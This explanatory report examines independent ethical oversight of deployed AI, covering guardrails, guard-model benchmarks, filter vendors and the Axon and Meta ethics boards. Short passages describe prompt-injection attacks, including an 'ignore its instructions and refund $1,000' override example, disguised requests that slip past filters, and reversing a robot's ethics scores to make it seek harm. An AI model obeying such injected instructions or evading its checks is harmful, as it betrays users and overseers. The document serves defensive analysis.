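# Independent ethical governance layers in deployed AI systems: what exists and why they are rare

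## What an independent ethical layer is and how to recognise one

An independent ethical governance layer is a check on a working AI system that judges its conduct by ethical standards, answers to neither the company that made the system nor the organisation that uses it, and can change what the system does. Many deployed systems have something that partly fits this description, such as a filter from an outside vendor, an advisory board, a yearly audit or a certificate. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a deployed system works, because people call nearly every part of it "governance".

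In this report, the developer is the company that trains the AI model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system on customers, staff or the public. A third party is any other body that neither of them controls. The pipeline is the full series of steps by which a system turns a request into an answer or an action. A governance layer is any part of the pipeline, or any body attached to it, whose job is to check conduct against rules rather than do the task.

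### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a customer tells a bank's AI agent that a $240 hotel charge is a mistake. An agent is an AI model that chooses its own next step and acts through software tools, so this one can look up the transaction, open a dispute and credit the money back.

Before the customer typed anything, the bank had given the model standing instructions on which disputes it may open, what evidence to ask for and when to call in a member of staff. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises companies to write such instructions from their existing operating procedures and policy documents, so the rules are the company's own. They are also a weak control. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an instruction makes a bad action less likely but does not block it.

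The message then goes to an input filter, which is one kind of guardrail. A guardrail is software that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs and can block or change them. In OpenAI's example, a user orders an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. One small model checks whether the message is relevant, another classifies it as safe or unsafe, a moderation service looks for abuse, and simple rules check its length and search for forbidden terms. The refund function runs only if the message passes. In OpenAI's toolkit, the agent by default starts work while these checks are still running and halts if the message fails one.

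The model now plans its steps and requests tool calls, and a permission check allows or blocks each one. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change records or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. On that scale, a transaction lookup would be low risk and an account credit would be considerably higher. An output filter checks the agent's reply for personal data that should not go out, a log records what the agent did, and some cases go to a human reviewer. OpenAI suggests sending actions such as large refunds and payments to a person until the company has grown confident in the agent.

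Each step has a usual owner. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) gives the most detailed account of who owns what. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, and it starts from the principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party. Whoever builds the application, here the bank's engineers or a contractor, is responsible for filtering inputs and outputs. The supplier of the agent platform is mainly responsible for safety controls around tools. The model's developer is accountable for the model's safety systems, and the framework's table lists the organisation using the system as "Not Involved" in them. The application's builders must provide a way for humans to step in, while the bank decides when staff should do so and trains them. The bank's risk and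 compliance staff decide whether the agent's logs fall under a retention schedule.

CoSAI's main tables have five columns, none of them for an outside checker: the model provider, the cloud platform, the agent platform, the application developer and the user organisation. The closest role is "AI System Governance", which covers risk officers, compliance teams and governance boards. CoSAI places it on the customer's side and mentions public authorities only where the work extends to enforcing regulation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on a scheme that spreads 247 control objectives across five supply-chain roles, again without an outsider. Agent 3SRM adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for whatever the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability.

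The omission is reasonable for the purpose of these frameworks, since someone has to be responsible when a system fails. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) cites the case of Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and lost. But the omission leaves every check in the pipeline to a party with a stake in the transaction. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, argues that choices about approvals, credentials and stored sessions are governance decisions as well as operational ones. At the bank, engineers and their suppliers make these choices.

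### Security, compliance and ethics

Vendors sell at least three different things as AI governance, and the hotel dispute can go wrong with any of them.

Security means keeping attackers out. The transaction record might contain hidden text telling the agent to reveal the cardholder's address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction buried in material the agent has to process, and a good input filter may catch it. Even in security, there is little outside checking. Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that companies test their agents' resistance to such attacks with their own methods, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

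Compliance means following a law or a contract. Consumer law and card-network rules may set deadlines for handling disputes, and a compliance check tests whether the agent met them.

Ethical judgement is about who gets hurt, whether the treatment is fair and whose rights are at stake, including the rights of people who are not customers. Perhaps the agent readily believes customers who write fluently and presses the others for more evidence until they give up. Or perhaps it grants nearly every small dispute, because a quick credit keeps customers happy and the merchant bears the cost. A family hotel that did provide the room then loses $240. The hotel has no account with the bank, and nobody in the pipeline is responsible for considering it. Neither case involves an attacker, and the bank may have met every deadline in both.

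The categories overlap. Anti-discrimination law makes some unfairness illegal, and a data leak is a security failure, a likely breach of law and a wrong to the person whose data is exposed. A practical test of whether a layer addresses ethics is whether it would ever flag conduct that is secure, lawful and good for the deployer.

Most of the guardrails in OpenAI's guide would not qualify as an ethical layer. The guide presents them as ways to manage privacy and reputational risks, and its output check is meant to protect the brand. Its moderation step does look for hate speech, harassment and violence, which are ethical concerns, but a narrow set. Its code example is a guardrail that triggers when a customer seems likely to cancel a subscription. Kaptein and colleagues define a well-governed agent as one that strikes the right balance between completing tasks and the legal, data-breach, reputational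 and other costs of running it. On that definition, the hotel's loss counts if it becomes a cost to the bank. Otherwise it probably doesn't count.

Even definitions of independent oversight can emphasise compliance. *Independent Oversight*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a board of experts without conflicts of interest who check that AI systems follow laws, regulations or standards. Such a board could do its whole job without addressing a harm that is lawful.

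### The ethical governor and the black box

The idea of a separate ethical component comes from robotics and is older than today's chatbots. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a project to the US Army Research Office on how autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war. Its central part was an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sat between the software that proposed a strike and the hardware that would carry it out. For each proposed strike, it turned sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compared these with two sets of constraints. It suppressed the strike if it broke any prohibition or if no rule of engagement obliged the robot to strike. If the strike passed both tests, the system then searched for the weapon and release point that would do the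 least collateral damage. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

A companion component told the human operator why the robot was refusing. Two people had to approve an override, and a message then went to military lawyers for later review. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that Arkin received $300,000 over three years, handed in a proof of concept and got little or no feedback. It was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the system. Arkin later told Robohub that the Georgia Tech group had developed another version, the "intervening" ethical governor, and was using it in work on health care.

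Alan Winfield, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, worked on a similar component for robots that move among people. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes his "consequence engine", which simulates every action open to the robot before it takes one. In the basic design, each simulated outcome gets a score for each person or robot affected: 0 if safe, 4 for a collision, 10 for falling into a hole. If all actions leave the human equally safe, the robot carries on as normal. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least bad for the human, even if that means bumping into them to keep them from falling into the hole.

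The laboratory trials used palm-sized robots, some of them standing in for humans. When one "human" was in danger, the test robot diverted it every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues also showed that keeping the ethical component separate and small makes it easier to prove things about. They rebuilt the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid and proved that a human never fell into the hole when the robot knew of the danger and had a clear path. They could not prove that humans never fell in at all, because the hole sometimes blocked the robot's path. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version that ran on small humanoid robots.

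Winfield's other proposal, made with Jirotka in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), was that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the recorder would store the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, so that accident investigators could find out why it chose wrongly. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield wanted the law to require such a device in all robots and some AI systems. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard in which the recorder is strictly passive, receiving data from the robot but sending nothing back.

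That standard went out for comment as draft 0.1. The recorder got as far as a trial in February 2024, in a staged warehouse accident with a powered exoskeleton. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. Volunteer investigators saw every reading drop to zero when the wearer fell, and correctly concluded that the power had failed. They could not determine whether the wearer had earlier pushed a colleague, partly because a fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log. Researchers continue to develop the governor's approach in prototypes, some of which *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) surveys.

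Both men separated the ethical component from the rest of the machine, but neither design by itself took control of that component away from the machine's owner. Arkin's governor would have applied rules that the military loaded into it, on weapons that the military owned. Such control matters because small changes can make an ethical robot competitive or even aggressive, as Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in three experiments in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. For example, anyone who can reverse a consequence engine's scores can make it seek out the outcomes it used to avoid. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering could not prevent such misuse and that preventing it would take governance frameworks backed by legislation.

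### Six questions

A test for independence must therefore cover people and money as well as software. These six questions apply to every arrangement in the following sections.

1. Does the layer judge ethical matters? Harm, fairness and rights count, and so do the interests of outsiders like the hotel. A layer that looks only for intruders or missed deadlines fails, whatever its name.
2. Who writes its rules and runs it? To pass, a third party must do both. A filter from an outside vendor is a partial case if the bank chooses what it blocks and how strictly. Checks inside the agent's own code fail outright, and Kaptein and colleagues call them self-regulation, since nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent.
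3. Who pays it, and who can dismiss it? Often the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. A public budget, an industry levy or a fund that the company cannot withdraw would pass.
4. Does it act before release, during operation or afterwards? Arkin's governor acted just before each strike, while Winfield's recorder is of use to investigators only once something has gone wrong. All three timings have their uses, but a pass requires action while the system is in operation, since that is when the hotel loses its money.
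5. Can it block or compel? Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, call binding authority essential for an ethics committee. They then describe it as recommendations that influence decisions, budgets and timelines, which is a good deal weaker. A pass requires that the company cannot simply decline.
6. Are its findings public? Publication with private details removed is enough. A confidential report to the bank's directors is not.

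Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, would treat the second question as all or nothing. On this argument, a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing at all, and the same goes for a developer that oversees its own model. This is persuasive when one company designs the checks, runs them and reports on them. It is less helpful for the many cases of partial independence. Auditing is among Sawaf's own examples of a judgement that needs separation, yet companies commonly choose and pay their financial auditors. The committee that Drukarch and Viktorova recommend is independent of a project's leaders but can still be part of the company.

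Independence is also hard to combine with access. A regulator may be independent by statute and still rely on the company for every document it reads. Sawaf argues that insiders have access but lack independence, and that outsiders have the opposite problem. Sawaf proposes a judgement layer that connects to the system while it runs but stays separate from it, and whose decisions can be inspected. This would be a strong arrangement if someone built it, but it would still leave open who pays for the layer and who may switch it off.

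Independence is thus a matter of degree, and the term has two useful senses. In the strict sense, an independent ethical layer passes all six questions. In the loose sense, it judges at least some ethical matters and a third party has at least some control over its rules or operation, whatever the answers to the other four questions. An in-house ethics team meets neither sense, nor does an outside vendor's filter that checks only for security threats. An arrangement can do a lot of good without meeting the strict sense, and the loose sense includes some very weak arrangements, such as an outside adviser whom the company pays, can dismiss and is free to ignore. If the bank puts another company's safety filter in front of its dispute agent, whether the filter meets the loose sense depends on what it looks for and who controls its settings.

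## Safety filters bought from outside companies

A bank that buys such a filter gets software that intercepts each message and a definition of what the software should block. The software works in much the same way whichever company sells it. The definition matters more for independence, and in most cases the bank writes it or can change it.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

The filter first has to intercept the message. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail a filter that Uber built for its own customer-facing agents. Uber's software holds each request until a check has finished, passes it to the agent, and then holds the agent's reply for a second check. It does not examine what the agent does in between. At the bank, a filter in those two positions would check the customer's complaint and the agent's answer, but not the instruction that credits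 $240 to the account. The permission check on the payment tool would have to stop the credit.

Next, the filter classifies the message. Fixed rules, such as a list of banned words, are fast and predictable, but a user can evade them by rewording the message. Many filters therefore use a guard model, an AI model that classifies text or actions as allowed or not.

Uber compared four designs. The first converted each message into numbers that represent its meaning and looked for the closest match among stored examples. It was the fastest, but engineers had to keep the examples up to date for every agent. The second, a model fine-tuned on examples from particular agents, did worse on agents that were new to it. The third combined matching with a language model, and was accurate but complicated to run. Uber chose the fourth, which uses only a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model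 reads a written description of what the agent may do and answers either "allow" or "block".

Guard models get their rules in one of two ways. In the older method, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people label thousands of examples under a written policy and the model learns to imitate the labels. Because the model learns only from the labels, changing the rules requires retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download, instead takes the policy as an input along with each message, so a company can change its rules by editing a document. This method is slower, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

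A guard model often produces a score for how likely a message is to be unsafe, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to block the message. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes how this works for one of Meta's guard models. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the software uses the probability that the answer starts with "unsafe" as the score. If the bank sets its threshold at 0.5, a message that scores 0.4 goes through. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.3, the same message is blocked, even though the model hasn't changed.

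A practitioner writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, divides what the filter can do next into allow, constrain, and stop or escalate. Constraining includes hiding an account number or taking away the agent's access to a tool. The bank's filter could pass the hotel complaint, remove a card number from the reply, refuse to continue, or send the case to an employee, and it would log what it did. The practitioner separates deciding from enforcing because many companies own software that scores a risk but have nothing connected to it that can interrupt the work. The practitioner thinks most corporate AI systems are in that position, and that in most companies no single team is clearly responsible for fixing it.

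### Who writes the policy

Specialist vendors such as Lakera sell detectors that customers access over the internet. The vendor trains the detector, and so decides what counts as an attack or an abusive message. The customer chooses which checks to run, how sensitive they should be and what happens when a check flags something.

Cloud providers divide the work similarly. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails lets a customer set the strength of ready-made filters for categories such as hate and violence, and add its own banned topics. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes the filters from Google, Nvidia and IBM as also customisable, but complex to integrate.

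AI developers also release guard models for others to run on their own computers. Meta's Llama Guard comes closest to having an outside rulebook, because its third version follows a hazard list from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy, hate and elections. But Meta shows users how to replace the category descriptions with their own.

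gpt-oss-safeguard leaves the rulebook to its user. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the approach "bring-your-own-policy" and leaves the categories, definitions and thresholds to the company that runs the model. Other recent guard models do the same. *RePolicy* (2026), which compares 19 models as judges of agent behaviour, includes several with predefined categories, such as Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. It also includes DynaGuard, which enforces whatever the user defines, and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which judges by criteria supplied to it.

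This flexibility is useful because, as Islam and Surdeanu point out, what counts as appropriate varies with culture, region and organisation. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that may want to catch posts about cheating. No general list of hazards would include that. But the same flexibility lets a company set rules that protect only itself. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) mentions an index from the vendor Guardrails AI that scores 24 filters in six categories, one of which is whether a chatbot mentions a competitor.

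Uber's policies come from its own product plans. A language model reads the agent's code and specifications and drafts a list of requests that the agent should handle. A new list first runs in "shadow mode", where it is tested on real traffic but cannot block requests. A human reviewer approves every list before it takes effect. This process is careful, but Uber runs all of it, and it checks whether a request fits the agent's job, not whether granting the request would wrong somebody else.

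A company can use a safety policy written by another organisation. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A consumer organisation could publish rules for payment disputes in the same form, but a bank using the model would still decide whether to load them.

### A million requests a day

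The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the bank's agents receive 1,000,000 requests a day, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break the rules. The filter catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000.

It therefore catches 950 bad requests, misses 50 and flags 9,990 good ones, so about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are right. The filter wrongly flags only 1% of good requests, but good requests are so much more common that a flagged request is about ten times as likely to be good as bad. For even half the alarms to be right, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of good requests while still catching as many bad ones. Having people review every alarm would be expensive, since at two minutes each it would take about 46 people working eight-hour shifts.

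The bank can move the threshold, but each move gives something up:

| Setting | Bad requests caught | Bad requests missed | Good requests blocked | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Strict | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one blocks 40 more bad requests but also 39,960 more good ones, or 999 good requests for each additional bad one.

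Whether that is worthwhile depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose each blocked good request costs the bank 50 cents and each missed bad one costs it $100. The bank then loses about $20,500 a day on the lenient setting, $10,000 on the middle one and $26,000 on the strict one, so it chooses the middle. If each missed bad request also costs someone outside the bank, such as a merchant, $900, the total daily losses become roughly $200,500, $55,000 and $35,000, and the strict setting is best overall. The bank has no financial reason to adopt it, because others bear the $900 loss.

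Strict filters also harm customers with genuine complaints, who lose time when their requests are blocked and may lose the money in dispute. If that harm is valued at $2 per blocked request, the middle setting is again the best. An outsider who set the threshold would therefore not necessarily make it stricter, but would at least have a reason to count the losses of merchants and customers.

Uber had to weigh accuracy against speed when it chose its model, and its limit for the delay was 100 milliseconds. One candidate approved only 7% of a general set of attacks and 96–99% of legitimate requests, but its median delay was 150 milliseconds. The model Uber deployed approved 15% of the same attacks and 99–100% of legitimate requests, and took 95 milliseconds. The fastest candidate took 81 milliseconds but rejected between a third and a half of legitimate requests in the tests. Uber reports that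 in live use the finished system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop.

### What researchers outside the vendors found

For some years buyers had little evidence except vendors' own claims. Waibl and colleagues observe that the index from Guardrails AI lists the company's own products at the top of most categories. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports one of the first broad tests by outsiders. Simply asking a general-purpose language model whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialist products. Their forum post about the work, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, says that third parties had almost never evaluated these products before.

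BELLS-O, the successor to that test, covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Its authors don't sell filters, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. Its test of incoming messages used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The table gives some of the results, with costs for prompts processed one at a time.

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
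|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Lakera Guard, default settings | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | free tier |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | $0.08 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | free |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
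| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The best specialised filters now match the best general models on this task and are typically about five times faster, so the 2025 result no longer holds for plainly harmful messages. However, scores differ greatly between products, and even a well-known one may score poorly.

The zeros in the third column are based on only 300 harmless prompts, so a filter that flagged none of them could still have a true error rate of up to 1.3%, by the study's own 95% interval. At the bank's volume, that rate would mean about 13,000 wrongly blocked requests a day. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline messages, where a strict filter would wrongly block the most requests.

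A filter's settings can matter as much as the choice of product. Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, unsafe and "controversial". Its 8B model caught 94.9% of harmful prompts when Waibl and colleagues counted controversial messages as harmful, and 82.3% when they did not. That 12.6-point difference is more than twice the gap between Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2.

People can evade filters by disguising a request, and the specialised products handled disguised requests poorly. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in similar disguises. The median specialised detector flagged about half of the harmless ones, compared with 14% for general models. Lakera Guard did much better on prompt injections, where it caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%. PIGuard, another dedicated detector, caught 92.1% with almost no false alarms.

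For an ethical layer, the results by subject are more worrying than the totals. On average the systems caught about 90% of requests about weapons of mass destruction and about 91% of those involving harm to children. They caught 74% of requests for help manipulating people, and 66% in a category called "integrity and quality", which includes a request for ways to take credit for a less technical colleague's work. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 38% of the manipulation prompts. Filters work better on obvious crimes than on ordinary shabby conduct, which includes the bank's treatment of the hotel.

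Filters also transfer badly from one set of rules to another. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several of them on material based on the EU's AI Act and gave each an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged 0.28 and Llama Guard 2 averaged 0.48. These are general content filters, so the low scores probably reflect a mismatch with the Act's rules more than bad engineering. Islam and Surdeanu found a similar problem when they trained a small guard model on one public dataset. It scored 87.7 out of 100 on test prompts from the same dataset, but 61.7 on messages that people had sent to a chatbot. Some of the drop must come from unfamiliar text, and some probably comes from disagreement between the two datasets' labellers about what is unsafe.

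Price is not much of an obstacle to having a filter. At the BELLS-O rates, a million requests a day would cost about $130 with Qwen3Guard, or around $4 if the bank processed them in batches. GPT-5.2 would cost about $490. More careful judgement costs more. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, and that it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content gets the slower check.

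Delay is a tighter constraint, particularly for explanations. In *RealGuard* (2026), plain classification took 29 to 68 milliseconds, depending on the size of the model, and a readable explanation added 218 to 245 milliseconds. A company as sensitive to delay as Uber could not add that to every message, but a reviewer or a wrongly blocked customer would want to know the reason. As a compromise, Islam and Surdeanu offer a guard model that marks the words behind its decision and adds very little delay.

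### Who bought the specialists

Most of the best-known independent vendors now belong to larger companies. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, from the research firm Forrester, counts eight deals in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion in total. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $650 million, and Cisco bought Robust Intelligence for an estimated $500 million. Check Point paid about $300 million for Lakera, and F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI. Forrester thinks the buyers wanted talent and speed, and feared being the only big security company with nothing to offer on AI. The startups faced tight customer budgets and could hardly hire enough staff to deal with a growing set of national rules.

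Those four buyers sell network and computer security. They did not train the bank's model and do not run its dispute service, so they remain third parties. New ownership has not necessarily made the products worse. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) tested filters on 80,000 Dutch-language prompts, and Cisco AI Defense, which draws on Robust Intelligence's technology, scored highest. But Forrester expects companies to buy the filters as features of firewalls and other security suites, alongside tools that scan models and prevent data leaks. The purchase would then fall to the bank's head of security, who has little reason to ask about fairness to merchants.

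Promptfoo raises a different problem. Its software attacks AI systems before release and records what goes wrong, and companies use it on models from many developers. But OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating "AI coworkers". The price is not public, though SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports a valuation of $86 million after a funding round in July 2025. Promptfoo had only 23 people, but more than 350,000 developers had used its tools, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

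A company comparing an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic or Google may now do so with a tool that OpenAI owns. OpenAI can decide which tests to write next, which failures to rate as severe and how quickly to support a rival's new model. It may also learn where rivals' models fail if customers share their results.

Bias could arise unintentionally, as it did in a benchmark by Waibl and colleagues. A small model from the French developer Mistral scored about 97% in their first run, which looked suspicious because they had used an uncensored Mistral model to write some of the test prompts. After they had those prompts reworded, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. If OpenAI's models wrote Promptfoo's test attacks, OpenAI's products could gain a similar advantage.

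In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo respond to the worry about independence by promising that the software will remain open source and continue to support a wide range of providers and models. They also argue that access to OpenAI's research will improve the tests. The open-source promise offers real protection because anyone can check the tests for bias and continue with their own copy if OpenAI neglects the project. Continued support for other providers depends on OpenAI's goodwill, since no outside body can hold the company to that promise, and the paid product that large companies use will develop inside a platform that OpenAI sells. A careful buyer could reasonably keep using Promptfoo and check important comparisons with a second tool.

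Harvey (2026), which sells AI agents for legal work, announced in September that it had acquired Guardrails AI and that the founders and their team would join its product and engineering staff. Companies download Guardrails AI's open-source guardrail framework more than 250,000 times a month. Harvey praised the framework but, unlike Promptfoo's founders, did not promise to maintain it. Harvey says it wants to strengthen the checks on its own agents. That may well make those agents safer for law firms and their clients, but the team will now build checks for Harvey's agents instead of for anyone's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini described Harvey in 2024 as backed by OpenAI, so both of the most recent deals are connected to OpenAI, though its link to Guardrails AI is much looser.

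### The bank's filter and the six questions

A purchased filter does best on timing. It acts during the dispute, before the reply is sent. If the bank also connects it to the payment tool, it acts before the money moves.

The filter can block a message, but the bank decides whether an alarm leads to a block, and can raise the threshold or switch the filter off during a busy week. OpenAI says that users of gpt-oss-safeguard decide "how, if at all," to act on its conclusions. The bank also pays the vendor, can end the contract, and keeps the logs private. A signed record of the filter's activity could prove that it was running, but would not make its findings public.

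Most filters partly meet the subject-matter test because they cover some categories of harm. Whether an outsider controls the filter depends on the arrangement. If the bank buys a service whose vendor defines the categories and runs the detector, the filter counts as an independent ethical layer in the loose sense. If the bank downloads gpt-oss-safeguard, writes its own policy and runs the model on its own servers, no outsider has any control, so the filter doesn't count even in the loose sense. OpenAI makes gpt-oss-safeguard, so it isn't a third party if the dispute agent also runs on an OpenAI model.

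The filter's usual settings wouldn't help the hotel, because every message in the dispute is polite and on topic. The unfairness appears only across thousands of disputes, and the filter checks one exchange at a time. The bank could write a rule that flags any credit granted before the merchant has had a chance to reply, and a model like gpt-oss-safeguard could probably apply it. But the hotel is not the vendor's customer, and the vendor can't make the bank write that rule.

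## Outside ethics boards at Axon and Meta

A filter vendor has no reason to take the hotel's side against the bank, but an outside ethics board might, because its members are there to ask who gets hurt. The bank's obligations depend on what it promised when it set up the board. It may ignore the board's advice if the board is only advisory, but must carry out the board's decisions if it agreed in advance to be bound by them. A company can also accept lesser duties, such as consulting the board before acting or responding publicly to its advice.

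Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board that could only advise, but the company had promised to consult it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has a board that makes binding rulings on individual posts. Meta must also respond publicly to the board's wider advice.

### Axon and the armed drone

Axon's AI Ethics Board reviewed the company's police technology, including ideas that had not yet become products. Its first report, in 2019, concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon left it out. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said at the time that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members also credited the board with persuading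 Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to promote laws on licence plate readers. They were judging their own work, but an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado also credits the board with getting Axon to give up face recognition, at least for a time.

In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would have used it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Its members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began work on a public report.

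On June 2, shortly after the mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones, triggered by AI-powered surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup for *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Four days after the announcement, nine members resigned from the board, which had 12 members according to The Markup and 13 according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

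The nine objected to the plan because they expected constant live surveillance to hurt communities that police already watch too closely, and they saw no realistic chance that the drones would stop mass shootings. The board had warned Axon against such surveillance for years. The nine also objected that Axon had broken its commitment to ask for the board's advice. They had always known that they were "advisory only", and Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time it hadn't asked for it.

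Smith paused the project and replied that the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Taser drone plans halted after ethics board resignations*. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he called it unfortunate that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman answered that Axon had no need to rush, because it was at least a couple of years from having anything to deploy.

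Axon could have consulted the board first and still had a public argument before the weapon existed, which Smith reasonably argued was better than having one afterwards. Friedman's timetable also makes the hurry hard to defend. The 8–4 vote did not stop Axon's work, but the resignations seem to have done so, since Axon stopped on the day they became public. However, the members could resign only once, and doing so ended their access to Axon's plans, which they had valued because it let them warn legislators and the public. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's headline.

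### Face recognition returns

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) says that up to 50 officers would take part and that no other force had tested these cameras. According to Malwarebytes, a camera captures anyone within about four feet of the officer and sends the images to a cloud service, which compares them with images of 6,341 people the police have already flagged. The officer does not see the results. Police and Axon say that unmatched images are deleted and that Axon cannot see the database.

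The trial is limited, and it doesn't flatly contradict Smith's 2019 statement, which was about "current" technology. Face recognition may have improved enough to justify reconsidering it, but Axon itself decides whether it has. The board's 2019 advice bound Axon only as long as Axon chose to follow it, and by 2025 most of the people who gave it had left. Sentinel Colorado reports that a former chair of the board was among those worried about the trial.

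After the resignations, Smith promised to keep seeking "diverse perspectives". Axon later formed another advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. It had also created a Community Advisory Coalition, at the old board's urging, to hear from community leaders. None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a product. Axon (2026) announced a new body camera in October with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, partly to run AI tools that do not exist yet.

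### How a complaint becomes a ruling

Meta announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when the company was under attack for leaving up hate speech and for taking down legitimate political posts. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and now has 21 members, including legal scholars and journalists from around the world. Users can appeal to the Board when Meta removes a post or leaves up one they reported, and Meta can also refer hard cases.

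The Board picks a small number of these cases, asks Meta questions and invites public comments. It then judges whether Meta followed its own policies and values and respected human rights. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of ruling. A standard decision is a full review with recommendations. A summary decision covers a post on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case. An expedited decision deals with an emergency and takes at most 30 days.

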